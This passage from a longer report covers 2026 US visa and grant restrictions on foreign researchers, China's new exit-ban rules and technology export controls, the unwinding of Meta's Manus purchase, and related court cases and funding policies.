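| Entry bans by country | In force as of July 2026 |
| Four-year limit on student and exchange stays | Struck down on 16 November; the government may still appeal |
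| Fees of $70,000 and $30,000 for OPT | Proposed in October |
| $100,000 fee for H-1B workers from abroad | Extended in September, but DHS has suspended it after court rulings |
| $103,265 fee for H-1Bs under the annual limit | Proposed in August |
| Visa policy against researchers of online content | Blocked by a federal court in July |

Foreign students in the United States have long been able to stay until they finish their course. A rule that DHS issued on 17 July, since blocked in the courts, would have admitted students and exchange visitors for at most four years, after which they would have had to apply for more time. It would also have stopped many students from changing subject or taking a second degree at the same level. About 1.6 million people hold F visas and 500,000 hold J visas, according to Times Higher Education's *Trump's four-year visa cap blocked in courts* (2026). The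 limit would have affected doctoral students most, since most American doctorates take five years or more.

DHS argued that fixed periods would let its officers regularly check for fraud and security risks (The Dispute Index, *DHS duration of status rule vacated*, 2026). But universities already report on their foreign students through a DHS database. Judge Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, found that the department had not properly considered using this system instead, according to NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and one of the plaintiffs. He also ruled that DHS had no power to restrict changes of course in this way. In September, when he first blocked the rule, he said the government's security argument bordered "on the absurd". In his November decision, he accused DHS of discouraging the very activity that Congress had created the F-1 visa to permit (Gibson, *Judge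 Vacates Trump Administration Limit on International Student Visas*, 2026).

The rule never took effect. The government appealed the September order, but the November judgment has replaced that order and may make the appeal pointless. As of 18 November, DHS had not said whether it would appeal the judgment. It has 60 days to do so, until mid-January.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge a university $70,000 for each foreign graduate starting OPT and $30,000 for each later period. A science graduate who used all three years of OPT would cost the university $100,000. O'Brien calls this the most damaging immigration proposal so far for American science, because more graduates enter the workforce each year through OPT than through any work visa.

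DHS describes the fees as a way to fight fraud and protect American workers. The US Chamber of Commerce accepts that some fraud exists, but objects that a flat fee falls mostly on people who have committed none, and that the proposal does not direct the money to catching those who have (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*). Its stronger argument is that the law allows DHS to charge the full cost of handling applications, but the department based its figures on the H-1B fee instead of calculating what OPT costs to run. Dozens of colleges told the government they could not afford to pay, and that passing the fee on would limit OPT to students with money (Alonso, 2026, *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*). Public comments closed on 9 November. Opponents can't realistically ask a court to strike the rule down until DHS issues a final version.

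In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker. USCIS explained a month later that the fee applied only to people outside the country, so a university did not have to pay it to keep a foreign graduate it already had. The fees for hiring a postdoc from abroad on an H-1B would have exceeded the postdoc's annual salary.

Judges have disagreed about whether the fee was legal. The American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy* sets out the sequence. In December 2025 a court in Washington upheld the fee, relying on a statute that lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners whose arrival he finds detrimental. The universities and businesses that had sued moved to appeal. In June 2026 a Massachusetts court held that the fee was a tax, which only Congress can impose. The government appealed, and the National Law Review reports that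 on 24 July an appeals court refused to let it resume the fee during the appeal because it had not shown it was likely to win. The president extended the fee for another year in September, and days later another judge blocked it.

The proclamation still stands. According to the immigration law firm Klasko, the Administrative Procedure Act covers only agency actions, so the Massachusetts court set aside the policy implementing the proclamation but not the proclamation itself. Employers who have already paid do not know whether they will be refunded.

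The Department of Homeland Security is now trying to reach a similar result with its own rule. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual limit. The department argues that fees may support the whole immigration system, including work by other departments. Universities are outside the annual limit and would not pay, but companies would, so a foreign scientist could find it much easier to stay in an academic laboratory than to take a discovery into industry.

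In June 2025 the president suspended all visas for citizens of 12 countries and some visas for citizens of 7 more, with limited exceptions. In December the list grew to 39 countries, including Iran and Nigeria but not China. The ban is partial for some of these countries, but it still covers students and exchange visitors. Stony Brook University's *Presidential Proclamation* says the ban generally does not apply to students already in the United States, but that they may not get back in if they leave. Applicants who had no visa by 1 January 2026 will probably not get one.

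These bans are hard to fight in court. The Supreme Court upheld an earlier one 5–4 in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), holding that the same statute gives the president wide discretion. Agency policies based on the bans have been easier to challenge. USCIS had stopped processing work permits, green cards and other benefits for people from the listed countries who were already in the United States. In June 2026 a court declared these freezes unlawful and called the national security concerns behind them "pretextual", according to Insight Into Academia's *Courts Deliver Setbacks to Trump Immigration Crackdown*.

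**Researchers of online content.** In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would deny visas to foreigners it considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December it barred five Europeans, including the leaders of organisations that track hatred and false information online. An association of technology researchers sued, and a federal court blocked the policy in July 2026. As in *Mandel*, officials were excluding people because of their work with ideas. Unlike Mandel's hosts, who contested one man's exclusion, these researchers could challenge a general policy.

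Even a rule that never takes effect may put people off. New international enrolment at American universities fell by 15% in 2026, after falling 18% the year before, according to Institute of International Education figures that Gibson cites. The four-year limit can't have excluded any of these students directly, but it may have deterred some who were choosing where to spend five years on a doctorate. Slower visas, travel bans and talk of fees may also have deterred them, and the figures can't be used to separate these effects.

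### Britain's screen by subject

Britain asks many foreign scientists what they plan to study before they apply for a visa. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which began in 2007, postgraduate students in listed subjects need a certificate from the Foreign Office. The list covers much of engineering, physics, chemistry, materials science and computing, including AI. The scheme was originally meant to stop knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading. The government added advanced conventional military technology in 2020, and since May 2021 the scheme has also applied to researchers who come to work.

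Applicants describe their planned research, education, publications and funding, which officials consider together. A certificate is free but usually takes several weeks. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and a few other countries are exempt. For other researchers, the requirement depends on their field, so a Chinese rocket engineer needs a certificate but a Chinese historian does not.

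The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 Chinese scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the rise must come from the scheme's wider scope, because in 2016 it did not cover employed researchers or most conventional weapons technology. Without the number of Chinese applications each year, it is impossible to tell how much stricter officials became with similar cases.

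The British approach suits the cancer laboratory's postdoc better than Proclamation 10043 does. Her degree from Harbin would count against her, but officials would also see that she intends to simulate tumours. The officials' job is harder, because they have to judge from a short description of planned research whether a method for modelling cells might be useful for something else. If the research later changes substantially, a student needs a new certificate.

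## How do governments stop researchers and know-how from leaving?

The cancer laboratory's postdoc can use an American visa only if China lets her leave. Customs officers can't inspect what she knows, so a government that fears losing know-how has to restrict the person who has it, by controlling either her travel or the work she may do. China has mostly restricted travel, and it wrote new rules for doing so this year.

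Premier Li Qiang signed regulations on entry and exit on 22 July 2026. The government published them on 31 July and put them into force on 15 September, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Much of the text deals with other matters, such as visa agents and dangerous destinations. Article 4 of the State Council (2026) regulations gives officials three grounds for an exit ban, a government order forbidding a person to leave the country:

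| What the Chinese citizen has done | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Served police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the person's home province once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after returning to China |
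| Broken export control, technology trade or similar rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | None stated |

The technology ground is the loosest. Immigration officers can ban a passport fraudster only after police have detained him, but Article 4 requires no earlier penalty for a technology breach. It also sets no maximum length, so a ban could last until the ministry chooses to lift it.

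A department that bans someone from leaving the country must tell them in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the ban, and how to seek redress. Article 6 of the regulations does not require this notice to come before the ban begins, although Song and Guan, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe it that way. Officials may also withhold notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Technology cases are likely to raise security questions, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at passport control.

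Under China's general law on administrative appeals, a person challenging a ministry's decision appeals first to the same ministry and can then go to court. This is more recourse on paper than a foreigner has after being refused a visa at an American consulate, but a Chinese court is unlikely to overrule a central ministry on a question of security.

Andrea Liu's postdoc stayed away from home because the United States might not let him back in. Chinese scientists who work overseas now also have to consider whether China would let them leave again after a visit. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) drew attention to the role that Article 4 gives embassies and provincial governments in judging what people have done in other countries.

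The regulations also affect foreign visitors. Officials may ask travellers for electronic data, and a Chinese university that invites a foreign scientist is responsible for the accuracy of its invitation letter. According to Han Kun, an institution that issues a false letter can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan (up to about $7,000). CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, warns that an older law may let China stop foreigners who break its export rules from leaving.

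### Which technologies may not leave

China's commerce and science ministries (MOFCOM and MOST) keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. The *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) has a short list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer restricted list of technologies that need a permit. The prohibited list includes methods for making rare-earth magnets and for cloning or editing human cells. China added some AI technology to the restricted list in August 2020, including the kind of recommendation system TikTok uses, while the United States was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. MOFCOM and MOST's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025) added several battery manufacturing technologies.

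In China, a company that wants to export a restricted technology must get preliminary approval from the commerce ministry before it can negotiate seriously with the foreign partner. It then needs a licence for the contract they sign. Officials can therefore stop a deal before the partner has learned much about the technology.

China defines exports broadly. Its technology trade regulations cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including transfers of trade secrets and technical services. A joint research project might qualify even if nobody sells anything. The separate Export Control Law, which covers military and dual-use items, applies when a Chinese citizen supplies controlled technical data to a foreign organisation or person, even if the data doesn't cross a border. A scientist in Shanghai who explains a controlled process to a visiting American may therefore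 be exporting it, much as under the American deemed export rule.

In July 2026 China extended its controls to the movement of staff. New regulations on overseas investment forbid investors from transferring prohibited technology by posting engineers abroad, organising people to work there, giving cross-border technical guidance or arranging training. Han Kun connects this ban with Article 4. If a magnet manufacturer sends an engineer to Germany to teach a prohibited process, the commerce ministry can punish the breach by keeping him in China afterwards.

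That does little to prevent the loss that seems to worry Beijing most. By the time an engineer has broken an export rule, the technology has usually gone, and an engineer who only plans to take a job in California may not have broken any rule yet. To stop her, officials would probably have to use a vaguer clause in the 2012 exit law. It lets a central department bar anyone who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, even if they have broken no export rule.

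Song and Guan suggest that companies conduct reviews when a core team moves abroad, when an employee joins a foreign competitor, or when a former employee takes part in joint research. They also warn that conversations and remote access might count as transfers. An employer that follows this advice could discourage many trips that the regulations allow.

### How Beijing undid the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as building a website. A Chinese start-up released it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore a few months later. That December, Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it was buying the company for about $2 billion. Because an American company was buying a Singaporean one, the Chinese government might have seemed to have no say.

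In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology trade and overseas investment. In March, according to press reports cited by CISTEC, China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. The Financial Times reported that the ban covered two co-founders while officials investigated. In April China blocked the purchase and ordered Meta to unwind it. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes the block as unexpected.

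Officials controlled the owners, the technology and the people together because no single control would have been enough. If they had blocked only the sale, Meta could have hired the engineers. An export rule for the code alone would not have stopped the engineers from writing something similar. Much of the product ran on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta was probably paying in large part for the team's skill in getting such models to finish a job. Barring the founders from travel kept some of that skill in China and gave Beijing leverage over a company headquartered outside the country.

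Even so, a reversal like this can't be complete, because Meta's engineers would still know what they learned from Manus's staff before Meta returned the shares and deleted the code.

China imposed the exit bans six months before Article 4 took effect, so it could already stop people from leaving in such a case. CISTEC thinks the new article gives China a clear legal basis for doing so again.

### Travel permission for AI staff

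The evidence for wider limits on AI staff comes from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. According to its May 2026 report, republished by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), Chinese government agencies had begun to require some leading AI specialists at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. The companies included Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and the start-up DeepSeek. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

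China has long limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state-owned companies. Those limits mostly did not apply to employees of private companies, though some of their AI engineers had to report foreign trips without necessarily needing permission. Under the new system, Bloomberg's sources said, officials choose whom to restrict based more on their importance to the country than on their rank or employer. The people notified include founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear how many others the limits cover.

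In September Bloomberg reported that spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking now also need approval even for short trips abroad, and that the government plans to add more people over time. Bloomberg added that this was not a blanket travel ban, and that it was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

If these reports are accurate, the approvals aren't based on the technology ground in Article 4, because nobody has accused the staff of a breach. Song and Guan write that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The approvals might be based on the 2012 national security clause, or on the state secrets law, which requires people with access to secrets to get permission to travel. They might also be informal, since a company that depends on official goodwill is unlikely to ask which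 law applies.

### Beijing's reasons and a possible side effect

In the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), China's immigration agency says the September regulations are aimed at illegal activity and won't affect ordinary travel for tourism, study or business. An unnamed professor at a Chinese police university adds that academic exchanges are safe because Article 4 applies only if someone has broken a rule and the conduct may also endanger security. This is a fair reading of Article 4, but it does not explain Bloomberg's reports about people who need approval without having broken any rule.

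Global Times also argues that other countries do similar things. Australia can refuse or cancel a passport to prevent harm to its security, and the US State Department can refuse one to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy. But these powers concern what a person is likely to do abroad, while the approvals that Bloomberg describes apply to people because of what they know.

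The United States also kept the Chinese rocket engineer Qian Xuesen from leaving for five years, partly because of what he knew about rockets. Qian, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 after officials accused him of being a communist, and he then tried to go home. The government let him go in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme. The delay did not make him want to stay, though it may have made some of his knowledge out of date.

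Bloomberg suggests that China's limits could force ambitious engineers to choose earlier in their careers whether to stay or go abroad. heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the limits could have the opposite of their intended effect. A new graduate can usually leave freely because she has not yet done important work, but if she joins DeepSeek and does well, she may need permission to attend a conference abroad, and her husband may later need it for a holiday abroad. If she thinks she might want to work abroad, the safest time to go is before she takes the job. Chinese researchers already overseas have a similar reason not to return.

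This seems plausible, but it's too early to test. Bloomberg first reported the approvals in May 2026, and American visa rules have also been changing since then, so it would be hard to attribute a change in the number of Chinese engineers abroad to either one. Beijing might also accept losing graduates who leave at 22, because although they take their talent with them, they know little about how DeepSeek trains its models.

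### The American rule on work

In October 2022, along with its first controls on AI chips, the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted what "US persons" may do to support advanced chipmaking in China. The term covers American citizens and green card holders wherever they live, people with refugee status or asylum, American companies, and anyone physically in the United States.

Ordinary export controls apply only to items connected to the United States, but the US-persons rule applies even if every machine, part and document is foreign. A US person needs a licence to supply or service such items, or to help someone else do so, if they know the items will be used to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory that produces advanced chips. For processors, the Bureau of Industry and Security originally set the threshold at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, with separate limits for memory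 chips.

Suppose an engineer from Wuhan studied in California, became an American citizen and went home to work in a memory-chip factory. She can live in Wuhan and travel freely. But if the factory is advanced enough, she needs a US licence to repair one of its Japanese etching machines, while a colleague with Chinese citizenship does not.

Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese factories. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to consider changing their work, leaving their jobs or giving up their citizenship. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, unless the company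 had a Chinese majority owner. By then, Japan and the Netherlands had introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

The American rule interferes less with a person's life than an exit ban, because she can still travel and do other work. It also applies in more places, since it covers an American already in Wuhan, while an exit ban has no force over someone who is already abroad. The engineer could escape the American rule by renouncing her citizenship and staying out of the United States, but a scientist under a Chinese exit ban cannot lawfully leave until officials lift the ban or she wins an appeal.

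Taiwan limits travel more narrowly. Since 2022, people who work on sensitive technology with substantial government funding have needed approval to visit mainland China, and this requirement can last for up to three years after the work ends. The rule doesn't cover travel to other places or engineers whose work receives no such funding.

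## What changes when a government sets limits through research grants?

Taiwan's travel rule applies only to people whose work receives substantial government funding. Governments that pay for research can attach many other conditions to the money. A university accepts these conditions by signing an agreement, as it does with the Heidelberg hospital's terms for the cells. But the government writes the conditions, rarely negotiates them, and can sue a university that lies about complying.

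A university may lawfully refuse a grant. In a proposed rule on federal grants, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2026) cites a 2013 Supreme Court decision for the general principle that anyone who objects to a grant's limits can "decline the funds". But the court struck down the condition in that case because it made health charities adopt a policy against prostitution that also governed what they said outside the funded programme. The government therefore has wide freedom to decide what its money supports, but less freedom to use that money to control what recipients say elsewhere.

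Refusing a funder's terms is expensive, though. The National Science Foundation (NSF) plans to stop its grantees from working with listed foreign institutions. In *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, the University of Kentucky told its researchers that continued NSF funding, worth $37.3 million in the 2026 budget year, would depend on complying. While a laboratory that turned down the Heidelberg cells would lose one experiment, a university that refused NSF's terms could lose every NSF grant on campus, including those of mathematicians who have never worked with anyone in China.

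### NASA and the Wolf Amendment

Since 2011, Congress has attached a condition to NASA's budget known as the Wolf Amendment. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to work "bilaterally" with China or a Chinese-owned company unless Congress specifically allows it. NASA applies this to Chinese universities too, so its grantees can't use NASA money for a joint project with one.

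The Wolf Amendment doesn't cover projects involving several countries, or Chinese citizens who work for American universities. NASA can also make an exception after certifying to Congress that the work poses no risk of passing on sensitive technology. It did this in 2023 so that its researchers could apply to study lunar soil from China's Chang'e 5 mission.

People have sometimes read the amendment too broadly. In 2013 the organisers of a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California turned away Chinese scientists, and several American astronomers announced a boycott. Wolf told NASA that his amendment did not require excluding the Chinese scientists, and NASA let them apply after all.

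### What researchers and universities must declare

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, is mostly about disclosure. Scientists applying for federal money must list their jobs and positions, including unpaid foreign ones, and all their research support. This support can include a visiting student paid by a foreign university. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research security programme covering computer security, foreign travel and staff training. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the detailed guidance.

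Disclosing a Chinese position does not by itself disqualify a scientist from federal research money, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars funding for members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Broadly, this means a scheme linked to China, Iran, North Korea, Russia or certain listed institutions that also has objectionable terms, such as hiding the job from an American employer, handing over intellectual property without permission, or signing a contract that is very hard to leave. The definition excludes ordinary conference talks and open joint research. The offer that Betty Tsang turned down, which claimed all her patents, might have met it.

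Researchers must certify that they are not in such a programme. NSF (2025) added certifications for proposals submitted from 2 December 2025 and now requires senior researchers to take research security training.

Section 117 of the Higher Education Act applies to the university as a whole, which must report gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more in a year from any foreign source, so a German hospital that paid for a large study would be listed alongside a Chinese company. The Education Department opened a new reporting portal at the start of 2026, and in February the State Department agreed to help the Education Department check compliance and look for threats, according to Mayer Brown. By July the State Department was putting pressure on universities that took money from organisations on government watch lists, according to CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign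 entities*.

A university can already lose grants over incomplete reporting. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2026 over claims that the university had not disclosed enough about foreign funding. Under OMB's proposed rule, all agencies would consider Section 117 compliance when judging an applicant's risk. In *OMB Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), Ropes & Gray objects that the proposal has no time limit and does not distinguish between misidentifying a donor and a serious failure to report.

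### What a false answer can cost

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from anyone who knowingly makes false statements to get federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a university that never asked its professors about foreign jobs may be liable. The falsehood must be material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay. A private person, such as a former employee, can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

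If a university won a $500,000 grant with a false certification, the government could claim up to $1.5 million in damages, plus penalties, though the university would argue that the government lost less because it received the research. Most such disputes end in a settlement. Stanford paid $1.9 million in 2023 over allegations that it had not disclosed foreign support for 12 faculty members, and the Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over three NIH grants. Neither settlement included a finding of liability.

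If the university broke its contract with the Heidelberg hospital, it would normally face a claim for the hospital's actual loss. It would not owe triple damages, and nobody would go to prison. By contrast, a scientist who deliberately lies on a federal grant form can face up to five years in prison.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department relied heavily on charges of making false statements when it prosecuted academics under the China Initiative. Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, trade secret theft and hacking. He also asked prosecutors to look for "non-traditional collectors" of information, including researchers in universities and laboratories.

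The department never published a complete list of cases. MIT Technology Review built its own database and by December 2021 had found 77 cases and 148 defendants. Almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases involved charges under the main law against economic espionage and trade secret theft. About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial, but many other cases were still open or involved people outside the United States.

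Roughly two dozen of the cases concerned academics, most of whom prosecutors accused of hiding Chinese jobs or funding rather than stealing technology. The outcomes varied widely:

| Scientist | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Song Guo Zheng, Ohio State University | Hid Chinese support from NIH | Pleaded guilty; 37 months in prison |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about a Chinese talent programme and his taxes | Convicted in 2021; two days in jail, already served, and six months of home confinement |
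| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a Chinese university post from NASA | Acquitted in 2021 |
| Gang Chen, MIT | Hid Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2022 |
| Franklin Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a Chinese university post from his employer and funders | Appeals court reversed his last conviction in 2024 |

The case against Hu depended partly on the Wolf Amendment. Prosecutors said he had concealed his Chinese post to get NASA money he could not otherwise have received. The judge found no evidence that he had meant to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. In Tao's case, the appeals court held that the government had not shown that his false statement mattered to any funding decision.

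Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's national security division, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no prejudice in its decisions, but that grouping cases under the name of one country had created a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. Prosecutors could still bring such cases individually.

NIH affected more academics than criminal prosecutions did. According to Science, by 2023 it had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs. A university worried about its funding can dismiss a professor without proving a crime.

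### From disclosure to outright bans

Under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation law, the Pentagon publishes a list of foreign institutions and talent programmes that it links to improper technology transfer. Its reviewers consult the list when assessing grant applications. For several years, officials could respond to a risky connection by asking the university to manage it. In 2026 the Pentagon moved towards forbidding work with listed institutions.

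*Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon announced more than 80 "termination-related actions" in October and praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, described this as the end of more than 80 collaborations (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The Pentagon's phrase is vaguer, and the count does not show how many of the collaborations involved sensitive research.

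NSF announced in July that it would replace its case-by-case approach with a similar ban (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). Under NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, senior researchers could not use an NSF grant to collaborate with a listed institution or its employees. They also could not hold a position there or receive research support from it while the grant lasted, even for unrelated work.

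Ohio State University counts 12 government lists that NSF would use. The University of California, San Francisco notes that officials wrote them under different laws and for different purposes. The BIS Entity List, for example, controls exports, and an American laboratory may still write a paper with a listed university. Under the NSF policy, the laboratory could not use an NSF grant for that joint research. Science described the ban as covering nearly all Chinese research institutions, in an excerpt that the Society of Environmental Journalists published as *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*.

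The University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities* advises researchers that the ban will also apply to students and postdocs who leave for a listed institution. If the cancer laboratory's postdoc took a job at one, her old supervisor could not use NSF money to finish their project with her.

NSF has not yet explained what counts as collaboration. According to 文, researchers want to know whether it includes an open conversation at a conference, or co-authorship of a paper by people who worked independently. Universities will have to certify compliance when they apply, and Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns of False Claims Act liability. A cautious university will therefore probably interpret the term broadly.

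### NIH's rules on money, data and authors

Most of the cancer laboratory's federal money would come from NIH, which changed its rules for all foreign partners in 2025. Until then, an American university could receive a grant and pass part of it to Heidelberg as a subaward. That May, NIH stopped issuing grants with new foreign subawards, saying it could not track the money well enough. It has since been replacing them with separate awards, linked to the main grant, for which the foreign institution answers directly to NIH. This should make spending easier to follow, but it gives a small foreign group much more paperwork.

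NIH restricts access to data based on where researchers are located. The databases it closed to China and five other countries in April 2025 include detailed genetic data from thousands of American cancer patients. A research group in Shanghai can no longer get access by signing a data use agreement, whatever safeguards it offers, but a Chinese citizen at an American university still can.

Reports of limits on joint authorship should be treated with more caution. *USA restricts international collaboration* (Fisch, 2026) summarises a May article in *Science*, which found that NIH had informally told some researchers to get permission before publishing with foreign co-authors. Some had to remove papers from lists they had already submitted, and NIH told a few to stop particular collaborations. The health department called this a clarification of existing policy.

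NIH's published grants policy has long required grantees to get approval before adding a significant foreign component to a project, and its examples include collaborations likely to lead to co-authorship. But the policy covers research under the grant and does not forbid co-authorship in general. Informal instructions leave researchers unsure what they need permission for. Kevin Wozniak of COGR told Science that NIH treats a shared paper as one factor in deciding whether a grantee has broken the rules.

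### Proposals still pending in December 2026

OMB's proposed rule would extend the Wolf Amendment's approach to every agency. Grantees could not spend federal money on collaborations with covered countries or institutions. The ban would also cover travel and a share of overheads. An agency head could approve an exception if it posed no security risk and served the national interest. Universities could still fund these collaborations with other money, but a laboratory that pays for staff and equipment from several grants may struggle to keep a project separate.

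The OMB ban would be broader than NSF's. When Tsinghua University in Beijing recruited Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry, from Berkeley, it was not on the lists NSF planned to use. NSF grantees could therefore keep working with him, but under the OMB rule they would need an exception. Under the interpretation in Crowell & Moring's *Grants Overhauled*, the ban covers China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. It also refers to any "country of particular concern", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). The State Department uses that term for severe violators of religious freedom, so if OMB means the same thing, the ban could affect more countries.

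Ropes & Gray argue that Congress has authorised OMB to direct agencies on financial management but not to regulate grantees directly. The public sent nearly half a million comments on OMB's proposed grantmaking rule (Education Week, 2026). In September Congress barred OMB from finalising the rule until at least 11 December, and Zhang (2026) reports in *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill* that OMB's director was then aiming for 1 January. The rule was still a proposal on 7 December, according to McLean (2026) in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say*.

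| Measure | What it would restrict | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OMB rule | Federal money for work with covered countries and institutions | Proposed; blocked until at least 11 December |
| NSF policy | NSF money for work with institutions on 12 lists | Planned for the budget year that began in October |
| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries (SIRA) Act | Federal money for work with institutions the government considers a risk | Not passed as of 19 October |
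| Protecting American Research and Talent Act | Federal money for fundamental research with listed institutions and Chinese universities that support defence | Introduced in September 2025; still pending in March 2026 |

NSF could act before the OMB dispute ends because its rules have a separate timetable. Zhang reports that NSF has indicated it will first hold a second round of public comments on its wider grant changes. But the University of South Alabama tells staff in *Research Security* that NSF has already begun incorporating the restrictions.

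Moolenaar is sponsoring the SIRA Act, which would put into law a ban like NSF's, covering all federal research funding. Congress often adds such measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, but it left a stricter Moolenaar proposal out of the 2026 version after scientists protested. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so research provisions could be added or dropped. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

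### Canada's narrower test

Canada also uses grants to limit research with certain foreign institutions, but it considers the research subject as well as the partner. Since May 2024, its main federal funders have refused grants for projects that aim to advance a listed sensitive technology if any researcher working on them is currently affiliated with or supported by a listed institution. The technology list covers fields such as advanced weapons, quantum science and AI, and the institution list includes about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran.

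If the Shanghai group belonged to one of those institutions, a Canadian laboratory could still get a grant to work with it on studying tumours using existing simulation software, because the policy does not cover projects that only use a listed technology. If the two groups planned to develop a better AI method for the simulations, they could be refused. The Canadian test allows more harmless research than NSF's would, but applicants have to judge whether they are advancing a technology or just using it, which can be hard to know before the research begins.

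## What happens to science when researchers are cut off?

If the cancer laboratory cannot hire its Chinese postdoc, nobody can count the papers she would have written there. Economists estimate such losses by comparing researchers whom a restriction affected heavily with similar researchers whom it affected little. The study of DuPont's mice applied this method to a company's terms. The most careful studies of government restrictions cover the First World War, the American immigration quotas of the 1920s, scholars whose visas required them to return home, and the tension between the United States and China over the past decade.

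### How to count papers that nobody wrote

Suppose the American government starts to discourage work with China. American laboratories with Chinese partners publish an average of 10 papers a year before the change and 9 a year after it. Over the same period, similar laboratories with European partners increase their output, so the change probably reduced the first group's output by more than one paper a year.

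| Laboratories with | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese partners | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| European partners | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −3 |

If the laboratories with Chinese partners had also gained two papers, they would have published 12. They published 9, so the estimated loss is three papers a year, or 25%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if the government had done nothing. Researchers can't prove this assumption and can only check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

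The comparison group also has to be unaffected by the policy. Suppose one of the two extra papers at the laboratories with European partners came from a student who had avoided a laboratory with Chinese partners. Ordinary growth would then be only one paper, and the true loss would be two papers instead of three. This problem is common in studies of migration, because people who avoid one place usually go to another.

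### Scientists who lost each other's journals

In 1914 the First World War split the scientific world between the Allies, including Britain, France and later the United States, and the Central Powers, led by Germany. Journals from the other side arrived very late, and conferences shut out enemy scientists. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of scientists from the Central Powers. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to estimate what scientists lose when they can't follow the best work abroad.

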